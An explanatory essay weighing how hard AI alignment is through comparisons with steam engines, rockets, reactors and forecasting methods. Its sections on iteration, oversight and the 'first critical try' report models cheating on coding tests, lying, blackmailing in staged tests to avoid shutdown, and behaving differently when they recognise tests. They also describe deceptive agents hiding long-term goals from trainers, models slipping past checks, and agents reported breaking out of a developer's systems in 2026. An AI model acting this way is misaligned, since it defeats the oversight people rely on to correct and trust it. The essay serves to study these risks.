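# Judging how hard AI alignment is by comparing it with other problems in science and engineering

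## Judging a problem's difficulty by comparing it with others

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. The term applies to today's chatbots and software agents, but most of the debate about alignment's difficulty concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to be enough, and others think alignment is impossible. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, an essay on what the difficulty depends on, reports no consensus.

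The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of attempts to align one. Researchers have experience with weaker systems, but Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this experience comes from the easy end of the range. He considers current models fairly well aligned and is still very worried about later ones. As long as a person can read through what a model did and judge it, developers have ground truth (a reliable way to tell whether an output or behaviour was good) and can fix faults as they find them. That check stops being reliable when a system is smarter than its overseers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares overseers in that position to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

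Alignment has no track record of its own, so people judge its difficulty from the track records of boilers, rockets, computer security or mathematics. Forecasters have a fairly strict method for making such comparisons, and its requirements are useful to know before looking at how people apply it to AI.

### Outside and inside views

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he led in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never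 finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two kinds of forecast. The team's first guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the details and mechanisms of the case itself. Fox's answer supplied an outside view, based on the record of similar cases, which are called the reference class. The frequency of an outcome within that class is its base rate, and the base rate of failure here was 40 percent. Fox already knew this history when he guessed about two years, like everyone else.

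Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this instance a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an experiment that gives this some support. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their expectations were 20% lower, which was still too high but closer.

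Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a working procedure called reference class forecasting. It was needed because, on average, roads cost 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and railways 44.7% more, and these overruns did not shrink over the 70 years covered by the data.

1. Choose the class. It must be broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects.
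2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class, including the extremes.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, using what is known about it.
4. Adjust the result toward the class average, by more if such guesses have been unreliable in the past.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives a formula for the adjustment. If r is the correlation between past guesses and actual outcomes, then

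estimate = class average + r × (guess − class average).

Suppose planners guess $4 billion for a railway, similar railways have cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. As r rises from 0 to 1, the corrected estimate moves from the $7 billion average to the planners' $4 billion guess.

The first practical use, in 2004, was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a cost of about £319 million, made up of a £255 million base and a 25% allowance for surprises. Reviewers compared the plan with 46 completed rail projects and estimated a 50% chance that it would cost more than £357 million and a 20% chance that it would cost more than £400 million.

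Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast based on past cases can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both weaknesses matter for superintelligence, though they matter little for a tram project.

### Which class, and with what weight?

Choosing a class is difficult even for familiar things. The estimated chance that a particular aircraft will crash depends on whether one counts crashes among all aircraft, aircraft of that model, or aircraft the same airline has flown in the last ten years, and the aircraft belongs to all three classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have often treated it as a defect of the theory that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that versions of the main rival theories, including those that treat probability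 as a degree of belief, have the same problem, so switching theories doesn't remove it.

Alignment could go under new safety-critical machines, software that attackers probe, employees with interests of their own, or open problems in mathematics. One natural response is to use several classes and weight them by how well each seems to fit. If class i has base rate bᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the estimate is

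P = Σ wᵢ × bᵢ.

In an example with invented figures, two forecasters estimate the probability that a new kind of system fails badly in its first year. They use the same three reference classes and base rates, and differ only in how much weight they give each class.

| Class | Base rate of failure | Weight, forecaster A | Weight, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature machines | 2% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
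| New rockets | 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Software under attack | 95% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Estimate P** | | **21%** | **72%** |

Shifting a weight of 0.1 from mature machines to software under attack raises P by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.02), or about nine percentage points. More historical research would make the base rates in the middle column more precise, but the forecasters already agree on those. They disagree about the weights, and arguing for a weight means arguing about how the new system works, which is the inside view again. P also can't fall outside the range of the base rates. If the new system is unlike all three classes, no choice of weights will show that.

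Such comparisons may not deserve to be called an outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people who argue about AI now use the phrase for almost anything, including extending a trend line, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, or distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. In Kokotajlo's view, the phrase gives the other methods a scientific standing that only reference class forecasting has earned. Kokotajlo proposes dropping the phrase and naming the actual method, with "analogy" reserved for comparisons that involve few cases or a loose resemblance.

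One reader objected that people misuse plenty of good words, and another still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Both seem right, but Kokotajlo's warning about borrowed credibility still holds. Evidence from several hundred transport projects supports forecasts about the next transport project, but it gives no comparable support to an argument that alignment resembles one rocket programme.

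### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a reference class is suitable but hard to use because it contains no failures. For example, a system may have passed every test so far, and someone wants to know how safe it is.

Suppose it has come through n independent trials without failing. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

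(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures.

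The rule of three becomes inaccurate when n is small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 30 trials, the exact limit is 9.5%, compared with 10% from the rule of three. A single successful trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

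Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless from a small trial without adverse effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly, and for how long, the investigators looked for harm. That question is hard to answer reassuringly for alignment. Hubinger observes that the misaligned behaviour researchers have found so far was easy to detect, often because the model wrote out its reasoning, and that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rule of three gives no bound on how often it will misbehave in use, however many tests it passes.

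### Olah's five marks

Much of the recent discussion of alignment's difficulty refers to a chart that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted in 2023. Its horizontal axis runs from easy to hard, with marks at trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Curves over the axis show how likely different camps think each level of difficulty is. Anthropic's curve is highest between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible.

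How hard alignment is affects what should be done about it. Roger Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, notes that the Apollo program cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, so if alignment is about that hard, there is a case for far more funding. If it is impossible or nearly so, there is instead a case for not building the AI.

People read the chart in two ways, often without saying which. Some take "as hard as the steam engine" to mean the same total effort, so that one could relabel the axis in person-hours. *Understanding how hard alignment is* proposes a similar measure, the number of years humanity would need to build an aligned AI of roughly human generality if it refused to build one before reaching more than 95% confidence.

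Others take the marks to mean the same kind of safety problem. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* takes the steam-engine mark to describe a world where tests on weaker systems keep giving usable results up to superintelligence. Hubinger similarly places alignment at trivial or steam engine if it only requires training away faults that developers can easily detect. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP but accepts that the true difficulty could be close to it.

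A job's difficulty can differ greatly between the two readings. It might need few hours but allow no second attempt, or it might need millions of hours in which every failure is repairable. On either reading, each of the three middle marks is a single case, far short of 20 or 30, so by Kokotajlo's standard they are analogies.

### Counting the person-years

Dearnaley interpreted difficulty as effort and tried to quantify it. AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's ChatGPT, produced the figures as Fermi estimates, which aim only for the right order of magnitude.

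| Problem | Period | Person-years | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only |
| Rocketry up to Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the engineering |
| P versus NP | 55 years so far | 3,000–6,000 | Unfinished |
| Alignment | 25 years so far | 3,600–27,000 | Unfinished |

Most of the steam figure comes from boiler inspectors, who account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, at least two-thirds of the total. Inventors, physicists and safety engineers together account for 2,600 to 9,500. Whether alignment has already absorbed more effort than steam safety therefore depends largely on whether routine inspection counts as solving the problem. The inspectors' figure is also doubtful, because the note beside it gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Perhaps the figure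 is lower because there were few inspectors for most of that time.

For alignment, Dearnaley collected several estimates from the models and combined them into one range, from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum. One ChatGPT estimate was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, and one Claude estimate was 5,300 to 8,700. These two ranges don't overlap, and Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap. The geometric mean of the combined range is about 10,000 person-years.

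Dearnaley then asked how far steam safety and rocketry had got after the same amount of work. Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had safety valves, a partly finished theory of heat, and about a decade of boiler inspections. It reached 27,000 at about the time the work was finished. Rocketry passed 3,600 around 1945, with the German V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, when an American test missile could fly 200 miles, four years before NASA was founded. Dearnaley judges that alignment has made less progress than steam safety had after the same amount of work, but more than rocketry had. On that comparison, perhaps 10% to 20% of the work on alignment is done.

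Taken at face value, those percentages imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end is an ordinary steam-engine problem, and the high end is still less than a tenth of Apollo. But the total depends mostly on the percentage done, which comes from an inside view of how alignment research is going, not from the count. One of Dearnaley's reasons for placing alignment ahead of rocketry in 1954 is that stock-market investors are betting heavily on companies building and controlling human-level AI. Their confidence is weak evidence about control, since railway promoters were often overconfident. A person-year is also an inconsistent unit, because a researcher with a computer gets more done in a year than a Victorian engineer could.

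P versus NP does not fit a scale based on effort. Dearnaley guesses that it will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, about the same as steam safety and roughly a hundredth of Apollo, yet it sits to the right of Apollo on the chart. More staff would not obviously help. Mathematicians have shown that three broad approaches cannot succeed, and extra people pursuing them would add person-years without bringing a proof any nearer. Dearnaley recognises that past Apollo the axis measures how badly a problem needs a new idea rather than how much labour it takes. For such a problem, we can infer almost nothing about the hours remaining from the hours already spent, and Dearnaley describes the estimate of progress behind the person-years figure as very arbitrary.

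Dearnaley doubts that alignment is a problem of this sort, arguing that safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another, with cryptography among the exceptions. The history of steam engines complicates that argument, because Dearnaley also says that nobody could have done a good job of making them safe without thermodynamics, then a new branch of physics. Founding thermodynamics took an estimated 500 to 1,200 person-years, a few percent of the total for steam.

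## The view that alignment is ordinary engineering

People who place alignment near the steam-engine mark on Olah's chart expect it to progress as most dangerous machinery has. Engineers build a version, put it into use, see what goes wrong, repair it and build the next one. They don't need a complete theory at the start. The first version doesn't have to be safe either, as long as people survive its failures and learn from them.

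### Successive versions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this argument plainly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company. They argue that cars, planes and electricity became much safer because engineers tried successive versions in the real world and adjusted them when problems appeared. They say language models have improved in the same way, with OpenAI's models becoming far easier to control and far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They credit this improvement to years of releasing models, noticing problems and patching them, rather than to any single solution to alignment.

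That account leaves out at least one research advance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. In the 2023 interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*, Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said people preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. Patching alone didn't produce that improvement, but this doesn't count against the comparison with engineering, which has always drawn on new methods.

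Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is different because of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues question whether to expect such a sharp line. They see a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through that middle range, able to resist control only in some circumstances, while developers find and fix the systems' faults.

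Their other example is a programme of genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. After enough generations, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else. But people could observe problems and change course at each of the many intermediate stages. Barnett and colleagues think it would be wrong to say that humanity had only one try at making such a programme safe.

Both examples depend on time as well as gradual change. A human generation takes decades, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 between May and November 2025. Frequent releases give developers more chances to fix faults, but a fault that takes a year to discover may already be present in several later models.

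There are some reasons to expect the steps to stay small. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He doubts that any new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a very smooth trend. Others want to enforce small steps. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says the proposal would require labs to have safeguards before each step up. Such an agreement would be less necessary if small steps were certain anyway.

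### One generation at a time

In the 2023 interview, Leike said that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that people alive today might be unable to solve the problem. He thought they could avoid having to solve it by aligning only the next generation, which he called GPT-N+1, well enough to trust its help with alignment research. That model would help align its successor, and the process would repeat up to superintelligence. Leike also argued that checking research is generally easier than producing it, much as picking a good smartphone is easier than building one.

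By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that several earlier models cheated on coding tests or lied, and that he wrote a worried internal memo in 2025. He now thinks the memo turned out too pessimistic, because simple fixes worked. For example, most of those models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data and rewards aimed at this kind of misbehaviour, and its rate in tests fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

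Leike's immediate goal is a model that is as good at alignment research as its developers and that they can trust to do it. The developers could read and understand its work, because alignment is their own field. He reasons that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, such a model can too. He expects to reach this goal through many small improvements to existing models, adapting the safeguards along the way.

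The plan's chance of success depends on how many steps it takes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten generations has an independent 95% chance of being aligned well enough to help align the next. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. Developers can improve these odds if they catch a bad generation and redo it, so the chance of an undetected failure matters most.

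One reader of Leike's post objects that copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. The reader adds that every stage of research involves small judgments, from how to structure code to which results look interesting, so people couldn't check just the parts that require judgment.

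### Adoption as a filter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also confident that people can keep control, but they rely more on the organisations that use AI than on its developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, rather than give it more important work.

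Self-driving cars show how slow this filter can be. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. Because of safety concerns, each round could be only somewhat larger than the one before, and the process took over two decades.

The robot is an easy case because it misbehaves openly. A deceptive system would behave well in minor jobs and misbehave only after gaining enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect developers to keep working on it, using AI and their ability to examine a model's internals. They place their main defences outside the model, in measures such as better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment.

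Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk because, they say, it has no useful reference class. Their historical comparisons are mostly about how organisations adopt new tools, and there is real evidence about that. By their own standard, though, this evidence can't justify a low probability of catastrophic misalignment any more than a high one.

### What repair depends on

All these versions of the argument need four things to be true:

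1. Failures show themselves.
2. People survive them.
3. Engineers can trace them to their causes.
4. The lessons still apply to stronger systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI product that could at least be repaired. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it used a clue that came from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Hospitals could discover the failure because they eventually learned which patients had sepsis.

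Social media has been much harder to fix. Many people blame recommendation algorithms for harm to society, but researchers still disagree about what the algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with transport, where people can usually trace an accident to a faulty product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

A series of incidents in 2026 tested the first two conditions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a public account at the end of that month, but in August the incidents turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. As the engineering view predicts, the failures became public and people survived them.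 But outsiders did not hear of them for more than two months, and the trouble began inside a developer, before customers' caution could have filtered out the faulty systems.

### When nobody can check

Hubinger accepts much of the case for iteration and doesn't expect developers to fail if every fault is easy to detect. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that developers lose ground truth once a system is smarter than its overseers, and that they can't repair failures they don't see. A long run of successful repairs shows how well iteration works when people can check the results, but it is little evidence of how well it works when they can't.

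Hubinger also gives reasons to doubt that lessons from current models will carry over to more capable ones. He thinks of a model as able to play many characters, and training selects the ones that perform best. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training tends to favour simpler characters, including misaligned ones that resemble fictional AIs and do obvious things like blackmail. A more capable model can play a superintelligent character well. If that character is misaligned, it may hide its misalignment much better, and experience with removing the simpler misaligned characters may not help.

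The possibility that worries Hubinger most arises from training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business:

1. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own.
3. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned, so that developers leave their goals alone.
4. Training that judges only results then has nothing to correct, because the agent already behaves as its trainers want.

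At the last step, developers could keep testing and retraining without finding anything to fix. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He wrote in November 2025 that developers had done little training of this kind, so current models provide little evidence about it.

Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting an AI of hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence. This is a reasonable reply to someone who claims that today's models are secretly plotting, but Hubinger is concerned about later models. The comparison also fits those models less well, because office workers have long experience of coworkers and would soon find out if the cookies were poisoned.

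Leike agrees with Hubinger about the gap in the evidence. He says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", and that the problem of systems people can't understand remains unsolved. They differ more over how much to expect from AI systems that do alignment research. Hubinger also wants to automate this research, but he warns that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race between companies could leave too little time. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

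### Keeping the checks working

One response is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for them to judge alone. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. But Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. Alignment research is itself such a task, although he thinks researchers can measure progress in many parts of it.

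Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test, but won't clearly be better at not thinking about the pretence. Leike describes how Anthropic used interpretability during development to estimate how far Claude Opus 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests. The team found and removed a set of training data that had encouraged this recognition, and the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. To test interpretability tools, researchers also build models with known faults, called model organisms. They then know which faults the tools should find, but natural faults may differ from the ones researchers think to build.

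In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman of Anthropic assumes that nobody will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt will work, so he proposes to concentrate on catching failures. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman wants about half a dozen largely independent ways to detect a misaligned model, such as inspecting its internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring it after release. When one gives a warning, developers would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would repeat this until the warnings stop, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

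A simple model shows what the proposal depends on. Let a be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model, and q the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. If aligned models always pass and each retraining is a fresh attempt, the chance that the model developers finally accept is misaligned is

(1 − a)q / (a + (1 − a)q).

Suppose there are six checks, each of which misses 30% of misaligned models. If the checks are independent, q is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. If they all miss the same models, q is still 0.3. With these invented figures, the risk in the accepted model is:

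| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Six independent checks | Six checks that miss the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 23% |
| 1% | 7% | 97% |

Independent checks help a lot, but they still leave a sizeable risk if aligned models are rare. Bowman aims the plan mainly at scenarios where alignment is moderately hard, so existing methods can work but sometimes fail.

The formula is also too optimistic, because retraining isn't really a fresh attempt. Developers change whatever set off the warning, and may select a model that avoids the warning without being aligned, which raises q. Bowman thinks a full set of excellent checks might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, but a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three checks. He proposes that researchers build misaligned models designed to slip past the checks. If they succeed, the checks need work, but failure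 is only weak evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

Bowman intends all this for AI systems at about the level of human experts. Well beyond that level, he expects existing training methods to become less reliable, and a model might get past the checks in ways no human tester could have anticipated. Like Leike, he hopes that AI systems able to do research at a human level will be available to help by then. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar hope from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. Christiano expects that grading models' work better and fixing the ways they cheat on it will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

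## The view that alignment must work the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chiefly in the chapter "A Cursed Problem", that people can't make superintelligence safe by trial and error because its first serious failure would kill everyone who could learn from it. They don't dispute that trial and error makes machines safer when somebody survives each failure and changes the next design. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and Soares is its president.

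Their standard for success is low. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky says he would settle for a powerful AI that has a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky doesn't call alignment impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such a method is the ReLU, a component of neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For decades most networks used a more complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, because nobody had found and popularised the simpler one. Yudkowsky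 thinks researchers would find the equivalents for alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

### Before and after

The argument depends on the idea of a "first critical try", the first time people could not recover from a failure of alignment. Developers can test an AI and correct its goals before that point, but their methods must work by the time they reach it.

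*A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, illustrates the problem with a coworker called Bob. Suppose people are thinking of making Bob dictator of their country, and they first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. His options differ between the two situations even if his character and intelligence stay the same.

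Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it can take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this differs from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it in detail. Developers could also study the AI's internals to predict how it would think given a real opportunity. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and the first real test of the theory would come when the AI could actually take over.

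*AGI Ruin* argues that many alignment problems may first appear when developers can no longer trust what they see. One expected problem is that a superintelligence will deliberately look more aligned than it is. Knowing nothing else, Yudkowsky supposes that this problem is about average in how early it appears, so around half of the other problems would first appear after it, when developers may already be unable to trust their observations. Researchers could try to produce the late problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system. These three requirements don't depend on the figure of one half, which is a weak estimate because, as Yudkowsky says, it comes from ignorance.

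The supplement compares confidence in today's methods to confidence in Newtonian mechanics. Newton's theory made very accurate predictions for two centuries, with only small signs that it was incomplete, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Anyone who had used it to send a package between the stars at close to the speed of light would have failed. But engineers also used it to send astronauts to the Moon, farther than anyone had travelled before. A theory can hold under one large change of conditions and fail under another. The comparison shows that a good record can mislead, but it leaves open how much conditions change between a testable AI and a superintelligence.

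### Probes, reactors and attackers

"A Cursed Problem" compares alignment with three kinds of engineering, each hard for a different reason. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Jakub Kraus (2025) describes the lesson the authors draw from each.

A Mars probe's defects often show up only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it, because tests on Earth can't fully reproduce conditions on Mars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some teams do get such things right on the first try, and credit robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think AI lacks. The comparison doesn't fit AI in every respect. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that engineers can often swap components of a machine learning system without changing what it does, whereas a changed part can make a rocket fail. This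 suggests that machine learning systems are less fragile than rockets, but that doesn't help if the fault lies in the system's goals.

Nuclear reactors illustrate the difficulties of speed and a narrow margin for error. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number produced in the previous one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1.

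How fast it grows depends on when the neutrons arrive. In uranium-235, about 99.35% of them emerge at the moment of fission, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The remaining 0.65% come from the fragments of the split nucleus, mostly between a fraction of a second and about a minute later. From one generation to the next, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by

k × (1 − 0.0065).

While this product is below 1, prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction by themselves. Growth also depends on the delayed neutrons, and the delay gives an operator time to push in a control rod. The product reaches 1 when k is about 1.0065. Beyond that point, called prompt criticality, the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone.

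Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi stopped at a k of 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way to prompt criticality. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. At a k of 1.01, the prompt neutrons alone would have multiplied by about 1.0034 per generation. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, a reasonable figure for a pile of uranium and graphite, the same growth would have taken about three seconds. Raising k by less than one percent would therefore have made the reaction too fast for people to supervise.

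The proposed counterpart in AI is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. People play roughly the part of the delayed neutrons, because the loop runs at a human pace as long as each round needs human ideas or checking. A modest gain in ability could remove that need and let the loop run at machine speed. *AGI Ruin* also argues that an AI doing something powerful enough to matter is like a reactor core, in that it is safe only while its design keeps it safe.

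Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and had predicted what would happen on both sides of the threshold. Nobody has measured an equivalent of the 0.65% margin for AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably conclude that AI developers are working with less knowledge than Fermi had. But without that knowledge, Yudkowsky and Soares can't show that the margin for AI is narrow.

Computer security differs from bridge building in that engineers have to defend against opponents who deliberately search for weaknesses. Attackers look for the one strange input that breaks a program, and a superintelligence might look for flaws in its safeguards in the same way. This comparison applies only if a trained AI would in fact work against its safeguards, which is disputed.

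Failure is not final in any of these fields, though finality is the feature the authors rely on most. When a probe fails, its builders can send another. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a further page of the supplement, notes that if a nuclear power plant explodes, other people can learn from it. The comparisons show how engineers come to fail, but the claim that such a failure with AI would be final, and so lead to extinction, has to come from an argument about what a superintelligence could do.

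Kraus objects that other comparisons make alignment look easier. The authors concede some of this. Nobody can choose the physics of uranium, for example, but people who really understood AI could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks. The authors then list ten ways in which superintelligence is harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Weapons don't copy or improve themselves or make plans, and physicists can calculate roughly how powerful one will be before building it. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy. He counters that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence so far are mostly fairly harmless chat assistants. Those predecessors have looked less harmless since agents broke out of OpenAI's systems in 2026.

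### A steam vehicle without brakes

Michael Dickens argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that the requirement to succeed the first time could be fatal even if alignment is easy. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Seventy years of experience with pumps had given steam engineers no reason to think about brakes, because pumps are stationary.

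Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, and dying if anything is wrong with it. Brakes are a simple invention, but the builder could still die from leaving them out, because the need for them becomes obvious only once the machine moves.

In the corresponding story about AI, a developer finds and fixes the misalignment in a model that is not quite able to kill everyone, then scales up to superintelligence. The old methods fail on the new model. Small adjustments would fix them, but the model passes the tests that revealed its predecessor's misalignment and escapes before anyone makes those adjustments. Dickens also describes a developer who knows how to align the system but skips the work to beat a competitor. Dickens's offhand guess is that the chance of extinction from misalignment is about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods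 carry over to superintelligence.

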